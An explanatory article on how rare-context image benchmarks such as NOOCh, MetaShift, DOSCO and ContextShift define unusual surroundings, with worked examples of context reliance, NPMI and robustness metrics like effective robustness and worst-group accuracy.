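# Rare-context image classification benchmarks and what they measure about distribution shift

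## Why image classifiers come to depend on an object's surroundings

A rare-context benchmark is a set of test images that show familiar objects in surroundings where they rarely appear, such as a cow on a beach or a plane on water. "Context" means everything in the image except the object being classified, including the background, other objects, weather and light. Researchers test an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, on both these images and ordinary ones. The classifier is usually less accurate on the rare-context images, and the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, is the context gap.

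Context reliance is the part of a classifier's behaviour that would change if only the context changed. It differs from the context gap, which can also reflect other differences between the photographs. For example, the beach photographs may be blurrier than the meadow photographs. Context reliance follows from how people train classifiers, and ordinary testing does little to expose it.

### What an ordinary test misses

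Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers run the network on a training set of correctly labelled pictures and repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce its errors. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of pictures not used in training. The best-known collection, ImageNet, has over a million labelled photographs, usually in 1,000 classes.

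CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captions instead of labels. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the original training data at 400 million image-text pairs. One half of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for a sentence, and training brings the two lists closer together when the picture and sentence are a pair. To classify a picture, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the class whose sentence best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples for the task.

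The label or caption on a photo of a cow doesn't mark which pixels belong to the cow. If grass helps lower the classifier's error, training strengthens the link from grass to "cow", just as it does for horns.

Developers normally make a test set by shuffling one big collection of images and splitting it in two. This is a good way to check whether a network has merely memorised its training images, but it can't detect reliance on context, because the cows stand in front of grass in both halves. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three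 rules would also pass a test on new images of the same kind, so no number of such tests could show which one the network had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, which showed that the network had used position.

A test that can reveal it needs a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. For pictures of objects, it helps to split the probability of a picture into factors:

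P(object, context, appearance) = P(object) × P(context | object) × P(appearance | object, context)

P(object) is how common each object is, and P(context | object) is how often it has those surroundings. Their product is the joint distribution of object and context, which changes when more of the cows stand on sand. P(appearance | object, context) describes how the object itself looks, including its breed, pose, size in the frame and sharpness. An unfamiliar breed of cow in the usual meadow changes appearance but not the joint distribution. A rare-context benchmark should ideally change the joint distribution but not appearance. This is not always possible with photographs. For example, night counts as context under the definition above, but darkness also hides details of the animal.

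### Cows, camels and the best possible classifier

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on cows at the beach.

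Putting numbers on the story shows that even a perfect learner would do something like this. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the training set, grass appears with 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, and the remaining pictures show sand. Now take a picture in which the animal's own appearance favours cow by 10 to 1, meaning that animals with this look are ten times as frequent among cows as among camels. If appearance and surroundings vary independently within each species, Bayes' rule says to multiply the evidence. Grass is worth 95/5, or 19 to 1 for cow:

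- On grass, the odds are 10 × 19 = 190 to 1, a 99.5% probability of cow.
- On sand, the odds are 10 ÷ 19 = 0.53 to 1, a probability of about 34%.

So the best classifier for this training set labels the cow on sand a camel, because about two thirds of the training pictures with this look and a sandy background show camels. The result depends heavily on how clearly the animal's appearance distinguishes a cow from a camel.

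| Evidence from the animal's appearance | Probability of cow on grass | Probability of cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| None (1 to 1) | 95% | 5% |
| 10 to 1 for cow | 99.5% | 34% |
| 100 to 1 for cow | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1,000 to 1 for cow | over 99.9% | 98% |

Context matters most when the object is hard to see. Suppose every picture is equally hard, and the animal's appearance points to the right species ten times for every time it points to the wrong one. Going by the animal alone gives 91% accuracy on the training distribution, while going by the landscape alone gives 95%. Combining the two also gives 95%, because the landscape's 19-to-1 odds outweigh the appearance's 10-to-1 odds whenever they disagree, so the best rule ignores the animal. This rule beats the animal-only rule by four points on an ordinary test but gets every cow on sand wrong.

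When the animals are clearer, at 1,000 to 1, the best rule follows the animal every time and is 99.9% accurate on either background. The context gap is then zero, compared with 100 points in the earlier case, even though the landscape statistics are the same. If a benchmark's rare-context pictures also show smaller or darker animals, they make the task harder and increase the classifier's reliance on context at the same time, and the final score does not separate the two effects.

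The calculation gives the amount of context reliance that the data alone would justify in an ideal Bayesian learner, but the training method can make a real network rely on context more. In the stars-and-moons experiment, the network classified images by position even though shape was perfectly informative.

### People use context too

Context is still a useful source of information. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) reviewed evidence from psychology and computer vision and reported a general consensus that people detect objects more accurately and process them faster against a familiar background. According to the review, context has its clearest influence when an object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. One of its pictures shows a blurry street in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian, although the pedestrian is the same blob as the car, turned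 by 90 degrees. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that, in low-resolution images, people who were given only the context named the object about as accurately as people who were given only its appearance.

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) measured how the benefit of seeing an object's surroundings depends on the object's size. Viewers first saw a box marking the target's location, then saw the photograph for a fifth of a second and typed one word to identify the object. When they saw only the rectangle around the object, accuracy was 14% for the smallest objects and 67% for the largest. Adding the rest of the photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest.

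They also cut objects out and pasted them into other photographs, some of which had originally shown the same kind of object and some a different kind. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, tabulated the human scores:

| Object size (degrees of visual angle) | Original photograph | Object alone | Pasted into a matching scene | Pasted into a wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
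| 0.5–1 | 56.0% | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5.9% |
| 1.75–2.25 | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| 3.5–4.5 | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| 7–9 | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |

The benefit of the original surroundings shrinks from 46 points to 11 as the object grows, much as the cow calculation would predict. People recognise objects less often in a wrong scene than with no scene at every size, so they have a context gap too. The gap is harder to measure because pasting itself can lower recognition, and the largest objects did worse in a matching scene than alone. It is fairer to compare matching scenes with wrong ones, both pasted. That difference is about 12 points for the largest objects, 26 or 27 for the middle sizes and 13 for the smallest, which few viewers recognised in any pasted picture.

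Psychologists disagree about whether context in such experiments changes how people perceive the object or only biases their answers. Oliva and Torralba attribute the second view to Hollingworth and Henderson. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that the early studies used line drawings and forced choices, and that later critics found the effect difficult to replicate with that method. Having viewers type their answers does not fully settle the question either, since someone who sees a blur beside a keyboard can still guess "mouse". The dispute matters less for a classifier, which relies on context if context changes its output, even if only by biasing the answer.

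### When using context becomes a fault

Papers on this subject often call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation, a term with more than one meaning. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that changing the first variable does not change the second. The link between grass and cows is spurious in this sense because a cow is still a cow when the pasture is replaced with a beach. But by the same standard, nearly every use of context relies on a spurious correlation, including recognising a blob as a car because it is on a street.

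Arjovsky and colleagues use a more practical criterion: a correlation is spurious if we shouldn't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In their example, cow pictures come from two countries, and pasture appears in 80% of one set and 90% of the other. This difference is a sign that the link between cows and pasture depends on where the pictures were taken, and shuffling the sets together removes that evidence. By this criterion, the same classifier can be fine on a farm camera that always overlooks the same meadow but faulty in a phone app that people use at the beach.

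Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) make a stricter complaint in *FOCUS*, which introduces a benchmark of common and uncommon settings. They argue that people don't consult the surroundings when an object is plain to see, whereas current models do so indiscriminately. This seems the best way to distinguish reasonable from excessive use of context. A classifier that uses the street to identify a blurred object is doing what a person would do, but one that misnames a large cow in sharp focus because of the sand around it has given context more weight than the evidence warrants.

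In a recent study, Gairola and colleagues generated images of objects beside things that never appear with them in a large photo collection, and asked people to list what they saw. People's recall of the main object was 98.3% in scenes without the unlikely additions and 97.3% in scenes with them, so the objects were evidently visible. A network from Meta's DINOv3 family, fine-tuned in the standard way, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The same network trained with extra objects pasted into its images fell only from 100% to 96%. This suggests that the problem lies more in the training data than in any limit on what the network can detect, though pasting also accustoms a network to crowded images. On ordinary photographs, the gaps between typical and atypical surrounding objects were smaller, at 5.4 to 11.0 points across the current detectors and classifiers they compared.

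### The camera-trap study

Much of the literature cites one early measurement made with camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which fire automatically when something moves. The background hardly changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the view. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such locations. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on new pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine other locations.

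| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removes most of the surroundings and cuts the difference in error between familiar and new locations from 22 points to 11. But cropping also makes a small animal fill the frame, which is presumably part of why error more than halved at the familiar locations too, so we can't conclude that background causes half of the problem. With or without cropping, error at new locations was a little over twice the error at familiar ones. The new locations also differed in camera type and lighting, not only in scenery. The study established that error rises sharply at new locations, but it did not isolate context as the reason.

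*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) bases its measurements on camera-trap images and includes pictures of cows in odd places only as an illustration. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) incorrectly describes it as having trained a network on cows and camels.

In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attributed the drop in performance in new regions to both changed backgrounds and species missing from the training data. They proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier for the region on a smaller set of labelled images.

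Newer models have eased the problem unevenly. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model trained on biological data, at 546 camera traps. They cropped the images around the animals and gave the model a list of the species expected at each site. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was only 50 to 80% at another 162. Retraining on a site's own earlier pictures could make the model worse. Across 20 cameras with detailed results, it lowered average accuracy on later pictures from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method, which adjusted fewer of the model's parameters and compensated for the scarcity of some species, raised accuracy to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the failure partly to small, imbalanced training sets and partly to changes at the site in vegetation, season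 and the animals passing through. Because of these changes, P(object) and P(context | object) shift together even at a fixed camera.

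## How a benchmark decides which contexts are rare

Comparing accuracy on common and rare contexts requires first sorting the photographs into those two groups. "Rare" can mean uncommon in the world, uncommon in a model's training images, or hard for a particular model.

A plane on water can be rare by one of the first two meanings but not the other. In a harbour with a seaplane service, it is an everyday sight. But ImageNet has only two aeroplane classes, airliners and warplanes, and a small civilian seaplane belongs to neither. An ImageNet model has learned from many planes on runways and in the sky, but probably very few on water, so the combination is much rarer in its training set than in life. A photograph of a seaplane may not be unusual for CLIP, which has a much larger training set. A seaplane also has floats where an airliner has wheels, so if an ImageNet model misclassifies it,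 the cause could be the water or the unfamiliar type of aircraft.

Photo collections can also overrepresent a rare context. People photograph a cat in a washbasin because it is funny, so the scene is probably more common in photos than in real life.

A test of distribution shift needs contexts that are rare in the training data, because shift is defined relative to that data. But OpenAI never published CLIP's training images, and even open datasets rarely have labels for everything in the background. Benchmark builders therefore use a substitute, such as a list of uncommon settings written by hand, as in FOCUS, or counts from another dataset that has these labels.

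### NOOCh: two rules for the same photographs

*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes a procedure that fits most of these benchmarks. The builder writes a rule based on information attached to each image and keeps the test images that satisfy it. For camera traps, the information is the camera's number, and the rule selects images from cameras that supplied no training images. For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that existing networks misclassify, the information is the networks' output, and the rule selects images whose correct label got a probability of 15% or less. This is the third meaning of rare, and it covers images that are hard to classify for any reason, including blur.

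NOOCh ("naturally-occurring out-of-context challenge sets") uses two rules to identify rare contexts in a single collection of photographs. The photographs come from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined the objects. A companion set of labels adds outlines for sky, grass, road and other things without a fixed shape. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contains a cow.

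The first rule looks for large things that usually accompany the object:

1. Take the training photographs that contain a cow, and measure what share of the frame the cows cover and what share everything else covers.
2. Call something a context cue if, on average, it covers at least 5% more of the frame than the cows do. Grass passes this test for cows, road for cars and dining tables for bowls. Surfboards have two cues, sea and sky.
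3. Call a cow photograph a "hard positive" if every cue covers less than 10% of the frame. Call a photograph without a cow a "hard negative" if any cue covers more than 10%.

In symbols, step 2 computes A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y = 1], the average difference in area between cue C and object Y over the images that contain Y. Size stands in for ease of detection, since a classifier gains little from a cue that is harder to find than the object. (The paper's main text puts the threshold in step 3 at 1, meaning the whole frame, but its appendix gives 0.1, and only 0.1 fits the published counts.)

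The second rule uses the "gist" of the scene. Every COCO photograph has five captions written by people. A language model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the average of the five represents the photograph. The average over all the training photographs with cows represents a typical cow scene. A cow photograph that is too far from this average is a hard positive, and a photograph that is close to it but has no cow is a hard negative. Madras and Zemel set the cut-off separately for each object so that both rules select the same number of images.

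The two sets are the same size but contain different pictures. A picture of cows on pavement is hard by the first rule, because there is no grass, but ordinary by the second, because it is still plainly about cows. A photograph of a giraffe with some white cows in the field behind it is ordinary by the first rule, because there is grass, but hard by the second, because its captions are presumably about the giraffe.

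The giraffe picture suggests a problem with the gist rule. Captions of typical cow photographs mention cows, so a picture can be far from the average just because its caption writers ignored the cow, as people tend to do when an animal is small or in the background. The rule therefore selects for inconspicuous objects as well as odd surroundings. The first rule has a similar weakness. One of its hard positives for "aeroplane" is a photograph taken inside a cabin, where no sky is visible and the plane looks nothing like a plane seen from outside.

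Neither rule selects only rare images. Of the 2,585 test photographs with cars, 1,539 (60%) are hard positives. The share is 65% for bowls, above half for boats, fire hydrants and backpacks, and 12% for kites. A road may cover more of the frame than the cars do on average but still be small or missing in most pictures. "Out of context" in NOOCh therefore means that the usual large cue is weak, which is normal for some objects.

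The third meaning of rare also influenced the choice of tasks. Madras and Zemel began with 171 objects and materials, and for nearly all of them a trained classifier did worse on the images that either rule classed as hard. They kept 12, mainly those where the first rule's hard images raised the classifier's loss the most. The average over these 12 will overstate how much such images worsen performance for a typical object.

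The choice of rule changes the results. Madras and Zemel score each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random picture with the object above a random picture without it. With standard training, the average score on hard images was 0.865 under the first rule and 0.826 under the second. Bowls were harder under the second rule, which uses gist (0.642 against 0.749), while ties were harder under the first (0.742 against 0.822). A training method that concentrates on the worst-performing combination of object and cue raised the average by 0.046 on images chosen by the first rule and by 0.023 on those chosen by the second. This makes sense because the method used labels for each object's strongest cue, and the first rule selects images by those same cues.

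### MetaShift: distances between contexts

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) measures how far apart two contexts are, whereas NOOCh sorts images into hard and easy. It starts from Visual Genome, a collection of about 113,000 photographs with labels for the objects in each. For every class, it makes one subset per label, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence", and drops subsets below a minimum size, for example 25 images. This leaves 12,868 subsets across 410 classes.

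Many of these subsets share pictures, since a photograph with a sink usually has a tap in it too. Liang and Zou measure this with the overlap coefficient:

overlap(X, Y) = (images in both X and Y) / (images in the smaller of the two)

Suppose 60 cat photographs show a sink, 40 show a tap and 30 show both. The overlap is 30/40, or 0.75. Subsets with an overlap of at least about 0.1 are linked, which turns each class into a network of contexts. Spectral embedding, a standard method, then places the contexts as points in space, with strongly linked ones close together. The distance between two contexts is the straight-line distance between their points. Two contexts can be close without sharing any photographs if both overlap with the same neighbours.

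Liang and Zou tested whether distance predicts errors by training two-class models and changing only the training pictures for one class. In the first task, the test pictures were 129 photographs of dogs with shelves, and the cats in training were always on sofas and beds. Accuracy was 84.4% when the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, at a distance of 0.44 from the test pictures. It fell to 60.5% with bags and boxes, 35.7% with benches and bikes, and 24.0% with boats and surfboards, which were at a distance of 1.43.

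| Test pictures | Nearest training context | Accuracy | Farthest training context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs with shelves | 0.44 | 84.4% | 1.43 | 24.0% |
| Trucks with aeroplanes | 0.81 | 95.0% | 1.52 | 60.9% |
| Horses with barns | 0.44 | 96.4% | 1.44 | 72.9% |
| Cups with coffee | 0.16 | 88.8% | 1.31 | 27.6% |

An accuracy of 24% is far worse than guessing between two classes. In the training pictures, every cat was indoors and the dogs were on boats, so the model could learn to treat a room as evidence for "cat", much like the classifier that labels a cow on sand a camel. The result therefore depends on the cats' backgrounds as well as the distance to the training dogs. This may be why similar distances have such different effects. The dog model classifies only 24% of its test pictures correctly at a distance of 1.43, while the horse model classifies 73% correctly at 1.44.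 The distances can rank the shifts within one task, but they can't be compared across tasks.

The distance between two contexts doesn't measure how rare either one is. The contexts "dogs on beds" and "dogs on boats" can be far apart even if both are common, as in a seaside town. The minimum subset size excludes the rarest contexts. Some labels describe the object itself, such as "black" for a dog, so a few of the "contexts" are changes in appearance.

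In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) used the collection's labels to make an eight-class animal test in which no label appears in both the training and the test pictures of a class. A simple classifier trained on the output of a large DINOv2 network reached 90.6% accuracy overall and 75.9% on its worst class. However, different labels can still describe similar scenes, as with giraffes, where the training labels include "dirt" and the test labels include "ground".

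### DOSCO: contexts without names

Both approaches so far need someone to have labelled the surroundings. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *On-Device Domain Generalization*, which introduces the DOSCO benchmark ("domain shifts in context"). They ran a second network, one that recognises types of place such as kitchens and beaches, on seven existing image collections. For each picture, this network produces a list of numbers that describes the scene. A clustering algorithm then divides each class into ten groups of pictures with similar lists. Five groups, chosen at random, go into the training set and the other five into the test set.

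ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 77.4% on new pictures from the training groups and 60.2% on the held-out groups. A much smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, scored 64.0% and 42.9%.

The held-out contexts are absent from this training set, but they need not be rare. Because the split is random, a class's most common setting has an even chance of landing in the test half. If most photographs of one pet breed show a sofa, the sofa group could be the "shifted" one. The groups also have no names, so a reader has to look at the pictures to find out what changed. Zhou and colleagues report that the groups often differed in something other than place, such as viewpoint and contrast for aircraft, or style in one general collection. A 17-point drop on DOSCO therefore reflects both changes of scenery and changes in how the object looks.

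### Counting against chance

If a collection does have labels for both objects and surroundings, the obvious measure of rarity is a count. The trouble is that raw counts mostly reflect how common each thing is separately. A zebra on a road may appear in fewer pictures than a person on a glacier only because there are so few zebras. Normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would give:

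NPMI(o, c) = log[ P(o, c) / (P(o) × P(c)) ] / −log P(o, c)

P(o) is the share of images with the object, P(c) is the share with the context, and P(o, c) is the share with both. If the object and context were unrelated, P(o, c) would equal P(o) × P(c), so the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm would be 0. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and +1. The base of the logarithm cancels, so it doesn't affect the result.

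Suppose one item appears in 200 of 10,000 images and another in 500. By chance, they would appear together in 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10 images. If they actually appear together in 100, their joint share is 0.01, ten times the expected 0.001. In base 10, the numerator of NPMI is log 10 = 1 and the denominator is −log 0.01 = 2, so NPMI is +0.5. If they appear together in only one image, the joint share is 0.0001, a tenth of the expected share. The numerator is then −1 and the denominator is 4, so NPMI is −0.25.

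| Images with both | Compared with chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 times | +0.77 |
| 100 | 10 times | +0.50 |
| 10 | equal | 0 |
| 1 | one tenth | −0.25 |
| 0 | none | no value (−1 by convention) |

In this collection, a pair with these frequencies scores −0.25 if it shares a single photograph, and no such pair can score between −0.25 and −1. That score also depends on the size of the collection. With the same proportions in a million images, one shared photograph would give −0.5. A cut-off such as "below −0.2" therefore selects different kinds of pairs in different collections.

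Pairs that never occur together need separate treatment because the formula would require the logarithm of zero. They are usually assigned −1, the value that the formula approaches as the joint share shrinks. But this gives every absent pair the same score, however strong the evidence. If two unrelated items appear in 200 and 500 images, the expected number of images containing both is ten, and the probability of finding none is about 1 in 20,000. If they appear in 50 and 100 images, the expected number is 0.5, and the probability of finding none is about 60%. Both pairs score −1. A single photograph containing both items of the second pair would raise its score to +0.08, which means that they occur together slightly more often than expected by chance.

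Linguists have the same difficulty with words. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes negative values as unreliable unless the collection is enormous. One remedy it gives is to replace all negative values with zero, which is useless for a rare-context benchmark because the pairs with negative values are the ones it needs. Another is to add a small constant to every count. Adding half an image to each of the four possible cases (both items, only the first, only the second, neither) gives the first absent pair a score of −0.30 and the second a score of almost exactly 0. These scores fit the evidence much better. When a benchmark is built from pairs with a count of zero, like the images that Gairola and colleagues generated, there is more reason to call a pair rare if both items are common enough that some images would be expected to contain both.

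### ContextShift and the peak in the middle

NPMI can be used to test whether accuracy falls steadily as contexts get rarer. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tried this in *ContextShift* with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They calculated an NPMI score for each combination of the 80 COCO objects and 365 types of place, using counts from a separate detector run on about 1.8 million photographs of places. Pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

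These scores describe the collection of places, but the detectors under test learned mainly from COCO, so "rare" here is closer to the first meaning than the second. Counting with a detector is also somewhat circular, because if it tends to overlook objects in odd places, it will make those combinations look even rarer than they are. Zlotnikov and colleagues computed scores from the output of the five tested detectors, and these correlated with the original scores at 0.68 to 0.78. This supports the general ordering but can't rule out mistakes that all detectors share.

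For the main experiment, they cut objects out of COCO photographs along their outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds in which a detector found no objects. They softened the edges and adjusted the brightness to make the pasting less obvious. Each object appeared on 30 backgrounds, from the least to the most compatible by NPMI.

In 1,079 photographs that contained a single object, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Faster R-CNN, an older design, had the largest increase, missing a little over three times as many objects as in the original photographs. In a larger set that included pictures with several objects, the rise was 24% to 72%. False detections fell in both sets. The detectors usually failed by drawing no box, an option a classifier lacks because it must always pick a class.

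Rare contexts account for only part of the 227%. As a control, Zlotnikov and colleagues ordered the backgrounds by a meaningless criterion, the similarity in spelling between a phrase naming the object and one naming both the object and the place. Misses still rose by 40% to 126%, with no trend across the ordering. That rise must come from replacing the background at all, including any traces of cutting and pasting. When they instead ordered the backgrounds by how often the object and place occur together in COCO captions, the average change ranged from 15% fewer misses to 23% more. An average over backgrounds evidently depends heavily on which backgrounds it includes, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the average.

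Detection was best when object and place occurred together about as often as chance predicts, and got worse when they occurred together either more often or less often than that. The pattern held for five ways of blending the object into the background, from a crude paste to heavy smoothing.

Because pasting could still explain the earlier results, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,952 unedited COCO photographs. A network trained to recognise places labelled each scene. The researchers used these labels to calculate an NPMI score for each of 36,335 objects, then divided the objects into five equal groups by score.

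| Group by NPMI | Pasted objects: change in share with any matching box, compared with the original photograph | Unedited photographs: change in missed objects, compared with the middle group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | +29% to +66% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | (baseline) |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | +8% to +23% |

The unedited photographs show the same pattern, but more weakly. Average precision, a standard score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, was 23% to 35% lower in the lowest group than in the middle group, and 6% to 14% lower in the highest group than in the middle. So the assumption that rarer contexts are harder holds in the lower half of the scale but fails in the upper half.

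Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn very specific patterns in familiar combinations, such as the size and lighting of a sink in a kitchen, and do worse when a picture only partly matches them. This is plausible for a pasted sink, which may be too big or in the wrong corner. It is a weaker explanation for unedited photographs, which show the sink at its real size and in its real position.

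Two simpler explanations seem at least as likely. The first is that the five groups of unedited photographs contain different objects. Objects strongly tied to one kind of place include a lot of kitchen and office equipment, which is often small, crowded and partly hidden. A fair comparison would hold object type and size fixed.

The other explanation is that combinations with an NPMI near zero can be very common rather than moderately rare. Suppose people appear in 9,000 of 10,000 photographs and a street in 500. If the two occur independently, we would expect 450 photographs to show both, and with that number NPMI is 0. The earlier pair with a score of +0.5 had only 100 joint photographs. A detector trained on this collection would have more than four times as many examples of the "neutral" combination as of the "highly compatible" one. If detectors do better on combinations that appear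 more often in training, accuracy could well peak near zero. The results with COCO captions fit this explanation. When Zlotnikov and colleagues ordered the backgrounds by raw frequency, average precision rose steeply from the rarest combinations and then levelled off, with no decline at the common end.

When a benchmark compares only two groups, the choice of the common group matters as much as the choice of the rare one, because average precision peaks in the middle of the scale from rare to typical contexts. Suppose average precision is 30% below its peak in the rarest contexts and 10% below it in the most typical ones, both within the ranges that Zlotnikov and colleagues found. With the same detector and the same rare photographs, the gap is 30% of the peak score if the common group comes from the middle of the scale, but 20% if it comes from the most typical contexts.

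## How two accuracies become a measure of robustness

A rare-context benchmark measures each model's accuracy on common-context photographs (c) and on rare-context photographs (r). Researchers combine the two accuracies in several ways, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% and model B's from 70% to 57%.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | More robust model |
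|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context gap | c − r | 15 points | 13 points | B |
| Relative loss of accuracy | (c − r) / c | 16.7% | 18.6% | A |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − r) / (1 − c) | 2.5 | 1.4 | B |

Model A still classifies far more of the rare pictures correctly, so it is the better choice for almost any practical use.

The scores disagree because they define an equal loss differently. Two models have equal gaps if their accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points in rare contexts, equal relative losses if it falls by the same share, and equal error ratios if their error rates grow by the same factor. The error ratio penalizes accurate models especially heavily. A model that falls from 99% to 97% loses only two points but triples its error rate, which is a worse ratio than model A's. The ratio also can't exceed 1/(1 − c), which is 10 for model A and 3.3 for model B.

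In *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) used a version of the error ratio to study sixteen ways a photograph can differ from typical pictures of its class, including background, pose and size. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical ones and ticked the differences. Because about 80% of the pictures had a different background, the researchers used only each picture's main difference in their analysis.

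The denominator in ImageNet-X is the model's error rate on all pictures, including the unusual ones, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If a fifth of the pictures were rare, model A's overall error would be 13% and its ratio would be 1.9 instead of 2.5. If half were rare, the ratio would be 1.4. Ratios are therefore not comparable between collections with different shares of rare pictures. Within ImageNet-X, models handled differences in background comparatively well but had more trouble with texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes such as breeds.

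### The worst group

Another approach is to ignore the common pictures and look for the combination of object and context where the model fails most:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest value of accuracy(object, context) over all combinations

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) compared average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The combinations of bird type and background form four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

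Similar average accuracies can hide much larger differences in worst-group accuracy. When the researchers stopped training early, the standard method had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss had an average accuracy of 93.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%.

A low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than context. If a model recognised every landbird but only 60% of waterbirds on each background, its worst-group accuracy would be 60% even though the background made no difference.

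### Measuring distance from a line

More accurate models usually do better on both sets of pictures, so a high r may simply reflect a high c. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted pictures but loses 14 points instead of 5. They proposed effective robustness, which compares a model's shifted accuracy with what is normal for models of the same ordinary accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

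1. Test many standard models on both sets and plot each model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. Taori and colleagues used 78 ImageNet models trained without any special method for robustness.
2. Stretch both axes with a transformation such as the logit, logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a trend tends to bend near the top of an ordinary plot. The logit spreads that region out: going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers 0.70 units, while going from 50% to 51% covers 0.04.
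3. Fit a straight line to the transformed points. Converted back into accuracies, the line is β(c) = expit(w × logit(c) + b), where w is the slope, b is the intercept and expit reverses the logit.
4. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual one: effective robustness = r − β(c).

Suppose the fitted line has w = 0.9 and b = −0.6. It predicts about 80% for model A and 54% for model B, so A is five points below the line and B is three points above it. If a different collection of standard models gave w = 0.5 and b = −0.05, the predictions would be about 74% and 59%. A would then be one point above the line and B two points below it, so their ranking would reverse even though neither model's accuracies had changed.

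"Effective robustness" is not always calculated the same way. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for the ratio r/c, which is one minus the relative loss. According to the paper, this ratio and the distance from a fitted line rank models in the same order if their ordinary accuracies match, but can rank them differently if they don't. The paper's check against a fitted line used only 24 models, with ordinary accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, a range it describes as too narrow to determine the line well.

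### Why the points form a line

Effective robustness is only useful if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They transformed the accuracies with the probit, which is similar to the logit, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line.

| Ordinary and shifted test sets | Models | R² |
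|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Familiar and new camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Familiar and new camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer or on more pictures of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. The fit was much looser for camera traps, the closest case here to a change of context, and the pretrained models followed a different line from the others. For tissue slides from a new hospital, there was hardly any line. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new hospital's slides.

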